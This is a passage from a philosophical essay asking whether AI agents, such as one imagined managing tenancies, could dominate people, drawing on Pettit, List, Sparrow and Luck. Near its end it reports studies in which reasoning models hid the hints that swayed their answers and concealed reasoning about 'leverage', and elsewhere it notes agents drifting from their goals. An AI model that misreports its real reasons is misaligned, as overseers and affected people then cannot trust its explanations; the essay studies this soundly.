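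The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. These models are now old, and the best of them already came close to the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues also point out that training may have given models competing objectives, such as finishing promptly. A worker who stops measuring to get home for dinner is still an agent, and his other goal explains his behaviour.

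Good results can mislead too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with other aims might act helpfully because helpfulness serves those aims.

Hägele and colleagues therefore look at what happens when models fail. An agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a disorganised one should go wrong in different ways. They split a model's error into two parts:

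error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its error is all variance. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so half of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

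Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times per question on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance between runs. Size had mixed effects. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less, though the decline was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

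But this conclusion concerns only errors, and an agent that consistently pursues a goal can still err in inconsistent ways. If an archer hits the centre of the target 99 times in 100, and her one miss could land anywhere, almost all her error is variance, but her aim is still clear. The larger Qwen3 models also made fewer errors overall. The tests had known right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded such answers reasonably well. They worry that bias would become the main source of error where developers reward the wrong thing. Their results are therefore some evidence against hidden standing aims in these models, but they give little reason to doubt that the models pursue the goals people give them.

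Hägele and colleagues could reduce the variance by averaging several attempts at the same question, much as a company may get steadier decisions from a committee than from one manager. This is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average an action it has already taken, such as evicting a tenant, with other attempts.

### Keeping a goal over time

Managing a building requires keeping a goal for much longer than answering one question well does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026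 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Work of this length would be hard to complete by reacting to each moment separately, so these results are good evidence that models can follow an instruction through many steps. They are not evidence of standing aims, since METR sets the tasks. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works alone, and the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

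AI agents may drift from their goal when something pulls them in another direction. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. Some of the tests ran for more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Newer agents are steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift. Something similar can happen in a company when new staff learn from the files what their predecessors did and mistake it for the company's purpose.

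### The capricious tyrant

A system is not necessarily too irrational to dominate people just because its preferences change with the format of a question and it sometimes loses track of its goal. Human tyrants can be capricious too. Suppose a tyrant pardons a prisoner in the morning and has him hanged that evening for no new reason. The tyrant's preferences are cyclical, he never keeps to a project for more than a day, and no single utility function would predict his decrees. His subjects are still no freer than slaves whose master punishes them on a whim.

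The tyrant is still rational over short periods. When he wants the prisoner dead, he gives an order that he believes his guards will obey. If they tell him that the prisoner has escaped, he sends them to search the woods. A roulette wheel wired to a trapdoor might kill as many prisoners, just as unpredictably, but it would never search for one who had escaped. The wheel does not dominate the prisoners, though whoever installed it may. So a dominator must be rational enough to choose an action that suits its goal on a given occasion, but its goals need not be consistent from one occasion to the next.

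MacDermott's measure shows the same difference. The tyrant may score close to zero if we look for one utility function behind a year of decrees, but he scores highly if we ask only how well the goal of killing the prisoner predicts what he does that evening. We can't invent a new goal for every action, because any behaviour looks purposeful if its goal is to behave that way. The search of the woods justifies attributing the goal to the tyrant, because it shows that he changes his methods when circumstances change.

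By this standard, current AI agents are rational enough to dominate. An agent that can complete work that would take a skilled person several hours connects goals with actions more reliably than the tyrant does, even if its mistakes are scattered. More intelligent entities may not be more coherent, either. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group ranked humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, but if incoherence disqualified an agent from dominating, it might disqualify some people and organisations before it disqualified a machine.

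A tyrant remains the same person and keeps his power over a prisoner even when he changes his mind. A model may lack that continuity if it gets a new instruction in every conversation. An AI agent whose goal ends with its task may dominate someone only while the task lasts, though that could be serious if the task is to decide whom to evict. To dominate a person for years, a system would need something more lasting, such as records about her and the authority to act on them, but not necessarily a single aim. If for ten years the same system holds a tenant's file and the power to evict her, she has grounds to complain of domination throughout, even if the system's instructions change every month. Whoever changes those instructions may also dominate her.

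## Whether the system could do otherwise: discretion and fixed motives

An AI agent that manages a block of flats may have a file on each tenant, a goal for the building and the power to evict. To dominate the tenants in Pettit's sense, it must also have the discretion to choose whether to evict them. One might doubt that a machine ever chooses anything, because a program in a given state does whatever its instructions determine.

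### List's conditions for free will

List takes up this doubt by asking whether AI systems could have free will. In his view, anything that meets three conditions has it:

- *intentional agency*: it acts towards goals because of its beliefs and desires;
- *alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it;
- *causal control*: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

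These conditions match distinctions that judges already draw. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who causes an accident does not. Judges don't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature, or whether he chose everything that shaped his character, because nobody could pass that test.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we best explain its behaviour by supposing that it does. He thinks that explaining something as an agent commits us to supposing that it has alternatives. For example, asking why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping makes sense only if stopping was an option.

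List illustrates causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention controls the movement because he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it, with the same intention, in slightly different circumstances. Suppose the building's AI agent evicts a tenant because it believes she has stopped paying. The belief controls the eviction if the agent would not have evicted her without it, and would still have evicted her if her last email had been worded differently. Researchers test for this kind of control by changing a model's internal representations and checking whether its answers change to match. If the eviction depended only on some quirk of the underlying numbers that corresponded to no belief or goal, the agent would not control it.

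List would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser explained its behavior better than the alternatives did. We could say that a chess program chooses the move with the highest score, but we can explain it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next, so it doesn't meet this condition. A system too complex to explain in any other way might meet it.

List treats a good explanation only as evidence of a capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. On this view, discretion doesn't depend on what people can explain, so a tenant's position doesn't change just because engineers come to understand the software better.

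The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems act only when people prompt them, so we should regard them as partners in human action rather than as acting on their own. List replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if something else has to wake it, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody specified in advance. A system that reviews tenancies only when a manager starts it each month could likewise have discretion during the review.

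### The objection from determinism

A program's current state and input usually fix what it will do next. If only one next step is possible, the system has no alternatives and therefore no discretion.

In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism. Some compatibilists deny that free will requires alternatives, but List can't do that, because alternatives are one of his conditions for free will. He argues instead that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system.

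Suppose that a system's circuits can be in any of four states. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which the system evicts a tenant, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which it lets her stay. In states 1 and 2, the system has the same beliefs about the tenant, the same goals and the same decision to make. Only one outcome is possible given the exact state of the circuits, but both are possible if we describe the system as an agent, using only its beliefs, goals and options. List holds that the description of the system as an agent is the relevant one for free will, because agents, not circuits, make choices.

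A determinist may reply that the future in this example seems open only because we don't know the state of the circuits. If they were in state 1, the tenant was going to lose her home. List would say that describing the system in terms of beliefs and options does more than describe its circuits imprecisely. Economists, historians and lawyers all explain people in this way, and would have to change their whole method if they stopped. There is an old dispute about whether such explanations show that human beings have real alternatives or are only a useful way of talking, and List doesn't claim to settle it.

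The dispute over determinism can't show that machines differ from human masters. If physical determinism removes a program's discretion, and human brains are deterministic too, then no slaveholder ever had discretion, and slavery did not involve domination. Few people would accept that conclusion. Pettit explicitly separates social freedom from metaphysical free will, and his example of a doorkeeper who can shut a door at his own discretion doesn't depend on whether the doorkeeper's decisions have causes.

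Adding chance to the machine wouldn't help either, because a program that evicted tenants according to a random number would be less predictable but have no more control over what it did. Being predictable also doesn't rule out choice. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it. Similarly, an AI system that reliably spared every tenant might be choosing to do so each time.

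### Sparrow's dilemma

The hardest case is a system whose good conduct is more than reliable, because its makers have built it so that it will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, considers whether such a design would leave people free. His remarks suggest a dilemma:

1. A friendly superintelligence either could come to want to harm people or could not.
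2. If it could, people would live at its mercy, and it would dominate them.
3. If it could not, it may not be an agent, and so not genuinely intelligent.
4. So either it would dominate people, or it may not be a superintelligence at all.

Sparrow thinks that a machine would have to be *unable* to act against our interests to preserve our freedom, and he doubts that anyone could build one. A guarantee of good behaviour would not be enough for him. In a passage that Luck quotes, he says that if a machine could "eat" us if it wanted to, we would still be subject to its whims. On the third step, he says only that it is "unclear" whether something with hardwired limits on its desires could be an agent.

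On the republican view, a machine that is not an agent dominates nobody, so the third step does not threaten freedom even if it is true. The dilemma therefore threatens freedom only if a machine can have fixed motives and still be an agent that dominates.

A machine that could never want to harm people might still want to interfere with them by taking away their cigarettes, cancelling their mountaineering trips or stopping them from marrying badly. All of these remove options, and the machine would have to decide in each case whether to step in. Fixed benevolence therefore leaves it a great deal of discretion over interference. To remove that discretion, the makers would have to give the machine a different motive that kept it from ever wanting to override people's choices, even for their own good.

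### Two senses of "can"

When Sparrow says that a machine can interfere, he may mean that it would succeed if it wanted to, or that it could come to want to. These usually go together in human beings, but they are separate facts:

| | It could come to want to interfere | It could never want to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| **It would succeed if it tried** | A kindly slaveholder | A superintelligence with a fixed motive against interfering |
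| **It would fail if it tried** | A would-be tyrant in a secure prison | A machine with the same motive and no power |

In the standard republican example, the slaveholder has the power to ruin his slaves and could come to want to, so we can't tell from it which of these facts makes him their master.

Pettit usually describes power in terms of success. An agent dominates someone if it could interfere "did their will turn in that direction", however unlikely that is. Kolodny has proposed a test that works the same way, which *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes. We imagine that one agent wills to invade another's choices, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what everybody else wills, and ask whether the invasion happens. The superintelligence would not count as harmless under this test, because we only have to imagine that it wills to interfere,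 not show that it could ever will this.

However, Pettit gives a different kind of reason for distrusting a master's good character. In a passage Simpson quotes, he says that someone who thinks interference is wrong may still come to prefer it, through weakness of will, malice or "a will for evil". This reason depends on what a person could come to want, so it applies to every human master but not to a machine that could never develop such a preference.

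Republicans therefore have to decide whether an agent dominates people if it could successfully interfere with them but could never want to. There is a good argument that it doesn't. Domination makes a person's options depend on another's will, and her options don't depend on that will if it could only go one way. A doorkeeper who could never want to shut a door would be no more of a threat to the people using it than a bolt stuck open.

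Pettit could reply that the machine actually has the power to interfere, whatever its motives. But he also holds that people are not yet dominated just because a dominating agent might come into existence. If the machine could not exist without its motive against interfering, a machine without that motive would be a different machine, and people would have reason to worry about it only to the extent that it was likely to replace this one. If the machine could lose the motive and remain the same agent, that machine itself could interfere, and it would already dominate people.

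This also helps with the case in which Pettit and Carter disagree, where a master is certain to be kind. A slaveholder may be certain never to give a cruel order and still be able to give one. The certainty may come from the fact that he will die in his sleep tonight, or that he happens never to change his mind. Pettit can therefore insist that this man's slaves are unfree, and accept that people would be free under a machine that could not want to override them.

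### Inner and outer checks

Nobody knows how to make a motive that strong. Developers shape a model's motives through training, and more training can change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit recognises only a few things that can reduce domination. External checks may remove the option of interfering, replace it with one that is worse for the power-holder, or put it "cognitively off the menu". An obstacle inside the power-holder counts only if it disables them, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Simpson reports that Pettit's own example is a phobia. Goodwill and moral conviction don't count, and Lovett denies that powerful people can reduce their domination at all by regulating themselves.

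A phobia, unlike a conviction, can stop a person from doing what he wants to do. A landlord who thinks it wrong to evict a family in winter will evict them if he changes his mind. A landlord with a paralysing fear of confrontation may want them gone and still be unable to tell them. Kolodny's test confirms this difference. If we imagine that the frightened landlord wills to evict the family but still has his phobia, the family stays. Unlike the first landlord's tenants, whose safety depends on what he wants, the frightened landlord's tenants are safe from him whatever he wants.

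Training might produce any of these restraints. Suppose developers train the building's AI agent not to evict families in winter, and it never does. It might consider eviction each time and reject it because it gives the family's welfare more weight than the rent. This is like moral conviction, and on Pettit's view it does not reduce the agent's domination of the family. Or the agent might decide to evict and write the notice, then stop before sending it because of something in its training that its own goals can't overcome. That would be like a phobia. Or winter evictions might never occur to it as an option. If a separate program blocked the notice, or the agent had no authority to send one, the check would be external.

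The agent would behave the same way in all these cases, so a tenant could not tell from its behavior which one she was in. But building a system "never to want" to do something, as people ordinarily mean it, is closest to moral conviction, since the restraint is part of what the system wants. A trained-in motive of this sort does not count as a check by Pettit's standard.

This means that a machine would dominate people even if it loved humanity, while one that hated them but froze whenever it tried to hurt them might not, because domination doesn't depend on how badly the power-holder feels towards anyone. Still, a phobia gives people less protection the easier it is to cure. A landlord who can get over his fear of evicting people with six weeks of therapy has the power to evict in six weeks' time. A superintelligence might be much better than a person at finding and removing obstacles in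 its own workings, in which case a phobia would not disable it for long. External checks face a similar problem if the machine is clever enough to get round them.

### Unshakeable people and companies with charters

When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, he is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took this to show that someone can act freely without being able to act otherwise. List disagrees because he thinks Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

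A slaveholder of equally firm character might say that he can't bring himself to hurt a slave. On List's reading, he means only that he refuses to, so he has discretion and remains a master. This reading assumes that a person could abandon their values, which is a safe assumption about human beings because illness, grief, drink or a persuasive friend may change even someone who seemed incorruptible.

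Simpson thinks Pettit's standard is too demanding. He describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy, who breaks a caste norm by taking water from a village well that upper castes also use. People lynched Dalits for this within living memory, but in Simpson's example all the villagers have come to reject caste as a tool of oppression, and the man draws water without a thought of danger. Simpson argues that he is still not free by Pettit's standard, because only the villagers' convictions stop them from attacking him. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's virtue, as older republicans believed.

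Ian Shapiro raises a similar objection to Pettit with a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black ones. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this depends on whether domination is the only evil in the case. Pettit can say that the bully has power over all the smaller children, and that the black children also suffer violence and fear. The white children's safety also depends on a prejudice that he might extend to them. These examples show that character matters a great deal to how people live, but they don't show that a character that could change removes discretion.

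A company is more like a machine than Luther is, because its founders can write limits into it. Suppose a company's charter forbids it to dismiss anyone for their political opinions. If the board can amend the charter by a vote, the company is in Luther's position. It could do otherwise by giving up a commitment, and its workers depend on it not to. If a court will reverse any dismissal that breaks the charter, the company faces an external check.

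The charter might also give the company no procedure for deciding such a dismissal. A manager might still send an angry letter, but nothing he did would count as the company's decision. The company would be unable to form a will on this matter, although it could still buy factories, set wages and sue its suppliers. Pettit similarly allows that teams with plans for only a limited range of situations have a will, but one that doesn't extend to everything.

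One reason to doubt that fixed motives might deprive a machine of agency is that agency belongs to a system as a whole, while discretion concerns particular matters. A superintelligence that could never want to override people might still choose among a million vaccine designs, change its plans as evidence came in, and decide which of two diseases to tackle first. It would easily meet List's conditions for agency. List also denies that free agents must control everything that formed their preferences, since no human does.

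Luck makes the same point with another example. Most people are incapable of forming a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of biological or psychological hardwiring, yet nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. He admits that this is only one desire and that Sparrow may have a much larger set in mind. If a machine could want nothing except to obey the last instruction it received, there might be little reason to say it had a will of its own. But a machine that lacked only the desires to override people would be far less limited.

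### Luck's comparison with God

Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly superintelligence would dominate people applies equally to God. He does not deny that such a superintelligence would dominate people.

Like Sparrow's benevolent dictator, God would interfere only for good reasons and would understand our interests better than we do, but we could not control the interference. Even if God consulted everyone before sending a flood, nobody could overthrow God. Some believers hold that God has already given people control by giving them free will. Luck answers that free will is only a precondition for the kind of control Pettit means. People also could not look God, or a superintelligence, in the eye as an equal.

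Luck answers the doubt about hardwired agents in the same way. A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, and a God who is perfectly free in Swinburne's sense, meaning free from irrational influences, cannot have irrational desires. People don't usually think these limits make God less of an agent, so Luck sees no reason to think a machine is less of an agent because it cannot have unfriendly desires.

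This last comparison is a good answer to Sparrow's doubt for anyone who finds such a God coherent, but it weakens the other comparisons. In Swinburne's account, God is good because he knows what is best and is free from any influence that might lead him to act otherwise. He would succeed in doing evil if he willed it, but he could never will it. A machine's goodness would depend on how its makers trained it, and a mistake, an attack or further training might change it. If discretion requires the possibility of wanting otherwise, the machine has discretion to harm people and God does not. Someone who hopes that God exists could then accept Sparrow's argument about AI without having to apply it to God.

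Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want to be completely free. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the machine in it dominates us. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, the most freedom we can have under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

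The example is a strong argument against building a machine that could never oppose human wishes. Such a machine might leave people free of domination, but it would not stop them from committing an atrocity. But the example compares this machine only with one that uses its discretion well. A fair comparison would include machines that stop people for bad reasons or mistake a harmless plan for an atrocity, because the makers would have to choose a design before knowing which kind of machine they would get.

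The need to stop an atrocity also doesn't show that anyone needs uncontrolled power. Police officers stop murderers under laws that limit what the police may do. Luck could object that a check held only by humans would be useless when humanity itself is the murderer, which is true, but the aliens could share control of the check.

Luck also appeals to parenthood. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of more important goods, such as adequate care and intimacy with their parents. She wants arrangements for raising children to involve as little domination as possible, and Luck suggests the same for superintelligence. He grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so the example shows only that domination is sometimes permissible. Parental domination is also easier to accept because children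 grow up and leave home. A superintelligence would have power over adults indefinitely, and Luck is not especially confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have that power.

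## Whether a dominator must be able to answer to reasons

A tenant who gets an eviction notice from the AI agent that manages her building will probably want to argue with it. She may say that its records are wrong, or that nobody should lose a home over one late payment. If the agent can't treat anything she says as a reason, we might conclude that it is a dangerous part of her surroundings rather than her master, or that it is the worst kind of master.

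These conclusions reflect two standards for what a dominator must be. On a thin standard, it must be an intentional agent that has discretion and is aware of its power. On a thick standard, it must also be a moral agent, able to judge whether its choices are right and to act on that judgement. Most adults meet both, so the difference matters mainly for organisations and machines.

### Conversability

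Pettit calls an agent conversable if others can engage it with reasons and it can give reasons for what it does. We can deal with a flood only by causal means, such as building a wall. We can tempt a cat off a chair with food, but we can't persuade it, as we could a person, that someone else needs the seat more. List thinks we can also challenge some organisations with reasons, because they can justify or reconsider what they have done.

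Pettit (2009) describes the capacity underlying conversability as recognising the considerations that bear on a choice and responding as they require, and adds that it comes in degrees. Exchanging sentences is therefore not enough for conversability. A parking machine that displays "card expired" gives the driver a reason of sorts, but it would display the same words if she were rushing a child to hospital.

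### Being fit to be held responsible

Conversability is closely tied to responsibility. List proposes three conditions that an entity must meet to be fit to be held responsible for what it does:

- *moral agency*: it can make normative judgements about its choices, such as whether they are permissible, and respond to them appropriately;
- *knowledge*: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it;
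- *control*: it has the control required to choose between its options.

A cat fails the first condition. A person whose captors have told him only lies may fail the second, and someone acting under a compulsion may fail the third.

A corporation can meet all three through its procedures. Suppose the delivery company gives a driver a third warning for lateness, and she appeals because roadworks had closed the only route. The compliance department checks the traffic reports, decides it would be unfair to punish her for the delay, and withdraws the warning. The company has received a reason, found out whether it was true, and acted on it. If the depot had hidden the traffic reports from head office, the company might have lacked the information to judge the case properly. If it had no compliance department or anything similar, it might have had no way to consider whether a warning was fair.

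One objection is that this ability is not the company's own, since the company responds to reasons only because some of its members do. List replies that the organisation need only respond at the corporate level, by whatever means. Another problem with the objection is that a company's responses can differ greatly from its members'. Every clerk who handles the driver's appeal might privately agree with her, but if no procedure lets them withdraw a warning, the company will not respond to her argument. Clerks at another company might not care about fairness at all, but still apply its fairness rules carefully because their jobs depend on it.

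### The ferry

The passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry concluded that the ferry company was careless from top to bottom and had terrible safety procedures, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls this shortfall a responsibility gap. A single person who had done what the company did would have been responsible. But no individual was fully to blame, and the law did not treat the company as an agent that could be blamed. List would close the gap by holding the company itself responsible, with penalties aimed at its assets or its permission to operate.

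The company did the passengers terrible harm, but that alone does not show that it dominated them. The harm came from dangers it neglected, not from a power over their choices that it could use or withhold as it pleased. If the company had known that the ship was unsafe and told passengers otherwise, it would have misrepresented their options, which is interference in Pettit's sense. The company might still have dominated its crew. If it could sack a sailor at will for complaining about safety, it dominated that sailor on every voyage, including the ones that ended safely.

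A rival line with a perfect safety record would have no disaster to answer for, but it could dominate its crew in the same way. So the conditions for responsibility don't automatically apply to domination, and the thick standard needs a separate argument.

### The case for the thick standard

One argument for the thick standard is that to allege domination is to make a complaint, and a complaint needs someone able to hear it. This doesn't show that the dominator must be able to hear it, because people can take their complaint to a legislature. But a defender of the thick standard can reply that a legislature is the wrong audience for part of the complaint. A slave may want the law changed, but he may also resent his master for treating him as property when the master could have recognised him as an equal. That resentment would make little sense if it were directed at something that could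 never have recognised anyone.

A related argument concerns membership of the moral community. Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes a view, associated with P. F. Strawson, on which only morally responsible agents belong to that community. If domination is a denial of equal standing within the community, something outside it can't deny anyone that standing, though it can still hurt them. Pettit's own test, whether people can look each other in the eye as equals, also suggests this, because it requires someone on the other side who can look back.

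These arguments correctly identify something missing when the master is a machine or an unfeeling organisation. A master who could respect his slaves but refuses to do so insults them as well as controlling them. But the insult is a further wrong, much like the inferior rank that Kolodny objects to. The slave still needs permission for whatever he does, whether or not the master understands what it is refusing.

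### Four test cases

The two standards give these results for a hurricane, an animal, a person who cannot feel remorse and a firm:

| | Thin standard | Thick standard |
|---|---|---|
| A hurricane | Does not dominate | Does not dominate |
| A guard dog | Probably does not dominate | Does not dominate |
| A slaveholder incapable of remorse | Dominates | May not dominate |
| A firm that sacks at will and cannot consider whether it is fair to do so | Dominates | Does not dominate |
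| The same firm with a working ethics committee | Dominates | Dominates |

The dog is probably not a problem for the thin standard. It has beliefs and goals and can keep someone shut in a shed, but a dominator must also be aware of having power over someone's choices, and a dog probably doesn't think of the person in the shed as having choices.

Apes are harder to classify. Pettit's book *When Minds Converse* (2024) traces the human capacity for judgement to conversation. If one hunter says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain, they have to settle the matter with evidence before they can hunt together. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, reports an experiment that he and his colleagues designed to test this idea. Three-year-olds who saw two conflicting clues about where a reward was hidden usually trusted the later clue and didn't check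 again. They were much more likely to check if another child's choice contradicted their own. Great apes checked after conflicting clues but largely ignored a partner who chose differently.

An animal can weigh evidence, at least about where food is hidden, without being open to correction by others. If an ape could also understand that another ape had options and that it could take those options away at will, the thin standard would imply that the first ape dominated the second. That would be surprising, but I don't think it would be absurd.

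The slaveholder is a greater problem for the thick standard. He plans carefully, understands what his slaves want and knows that they would leave if they could, but he feels no remorse and no moral argument affects what he does. A defender of the thick standard could say that the slaveholder is still a moral agent because he understands that slavery is wrong and doesn't care. This may be true of many cruel people. But List's condition also requires a capacity to respond appropriately to moral judgements, and we can suppose that he lacks it.

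Now suppose that he once had this capacity and is gradually losing it to an illness that leaves the rest of his mind intact. Since the capacity comes in degrees, he becomes less fit to be held responsible as the illness progresses. The thick standard wrongly implies that his slaves would also become less dominated, and eventually not dominated at all, even though he still owned them and could still sell their children.

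A master deaf to reasons leaves his slaves worse off than one who listens, because they can't talk him out of anything, but on the republican view he doesn't dominate them more. A master who listens to his slaves' pleas still decides for himself whether to grant them, so they have no control over him. His openness to argument makes mercy more likely without limiting his power. The thin standard requires only that deafness to reasons doesn't make a master dominate less.

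The firm in the last two rows of the table raises a similar problem. If the thick standard were correct, the firm could stop dominating its staff by abolishing its ethics committee. A defender of the standard might answer that the managers would then become the dominators. But if the firm's power belongs to its managers without a committee, it is hard to see why setting one up would transfer that power to the firm.

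The thin standard therefore gives better results, and it fits Pettit's view that even a team of lifeguards could dominate swimmers. A dominator's capacity for moral judgement still matters a great deal when we ask whether we can blame him and whether pleading with him is worthwhile before trying to escape.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's doubts about groups and robots

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that groups or robots can be morally responsible. They argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a group agent never escapes its members' control. Its members create it to serve a purpose of theirs, and that purpose becomes the core of its values. It can act only through its members' intentional actions. Hakli and Mäkelä accept List and Pettit's point that a group can hold views its members don't share, but reply that the members designed it to work that way. In their view,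 it is unfair to hold such a dependent agent responsible in its own right.

This is more convincing for a new partnership than for an old corporation whose current staff didn't help choose its purpose. But even if their view of responsibility is right, corporations may still be able to dominate people. Hakli and Mäkelä describe groups as dependent and subordinate *agents*, and a subordinate agent can be a master, as the plantation overseer is.

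The argument about groups doesn't apply directly to robots, because a robot can work without people continuously controlling it. Many writers therefore argue that robots lack a capacity that responsibility requires, such as understanding norms or reflecting on their own desires. Hakli and Mäkelä consider this a good strategy but note that engineers can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next model. So they grant, for the sake of argument, that a future robot could have every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. They still doubt that the robot would be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

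Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether people are autonomous depends partly on their past. One of his examples is Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because of values she came to hold in the ordinary way. An imagined colleague has exactly the same values because a manipulator secretly implanted them. The two think and act alike, but Mele considers only Ann autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers are to a robot roughly what the manipulator is to the colleague. Their *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't bear even part of the responsibility for what they do together with people.

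The comparison with the colleague is open to doubt. She presumably had values of her own that the manipulator overrode, whereas a robot had none before its engineers gave it some. In that respect it is more like a child. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then rejects them and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we could imagine a robot doing this. But they later grant their robot the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported, so it could apparently do much the same. List also makes the comparison with children, pointing out that parents shape them but aren't normally responsible for what they do as adults.

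The dispute about history matters much less for domination. A slaveholder might deserve pity rather than blame if someone had secretly implanted his wish to own slaves and his belief that he was entitled to them, but his slaves would be no freer. Likewise, tenants whose building was run by a machine would be no freer just because the machine's values had been engineered.

### Whether consciousness is needed

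Some philosophers think that a responsible agent must be able to feel. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, Raffaele Rodogno holds that understanding morality requires having feelings and knowing when they are appropriate. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could in principle reward or punish it, which is difficult with a robot that can't suffer. Gogoshin calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots can't be responsible, partly because they lack features such as consciousness and empathy. But she thinks we should look more closely at how people actually hold one another responsible.

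List holds that consciousness affects an AI system's moral status but not whether it is fit to be held responsible. Whether a system has power over us is also a separate question from how we ought to treat it.

If domination required consciousness, companies could dominate people only if they had experiences of their own, beyond those of their staff, and few people believe they do. Now suppose a slave discovered that his owner, who gives orders, makes plans and changes his mind, had never had an experience. The requirement would imply that the owner didn't dominate him, yet the discovery wouldn't free the slave. One could reply that only conscious beings have a real will. Consciousness would then be part of intentional agency itself, and the thin standard would require it too, but List's account of agency gives no reason to think that intentional agency requires consciousness.

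### Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike a guard dog, a language model can discuss its decisions at length. If the tenant asks the building's AI agent why it is evicting her, the agent may cite her late payments, consider her reply and apologise for any distress. But it is conversable in Pettit's sense only if the considerations it discusses are the ones that affect what it does.

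In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether AI models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

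In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

The two named models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. The hints were also artificial, and a model might report a serious consideration more reliably than a passing remark about a professor. But in newer work that points to the same problem, Gurnee and colleagues found signs of reasoning about "leverage" inside Claude that did not appear in its answers.

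A system can respond to reasons even if it explains its actions inaccurately. A company that sacks a worker for her politics but tells her it was for lateness has still acted for a reason, and might have to defend that reason if a court uncovered it. The false explanation matters because it leaves the worker arguing about the wrong thing, and even if she proves that she was never late, the company will find another excuse.

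The tenant could be in the same position. Researchers could test this by refuting the AI agent's stated reason and seeing whether its decision changes. Suppose it says it is evicting her for three missed payments, and she shows that the bank lost them. If it withdraws the notice, but would have kept it in place had her evidence been poor, the missed payments were probably a real reason. If it just gives a new justification each time she refutes one, its explanations don't affect its decision.

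An agent that gives in to every argument isn't conversable either. If it withdraws the notice as soon as the tenant objects and reissues it as soon as the landlord objects, it is responding to pressure rather than to the merits of each objection. In Khan and colleagues' hiring task, the models' ratings changed although the cover letters did not, which suggests a similar weakness.

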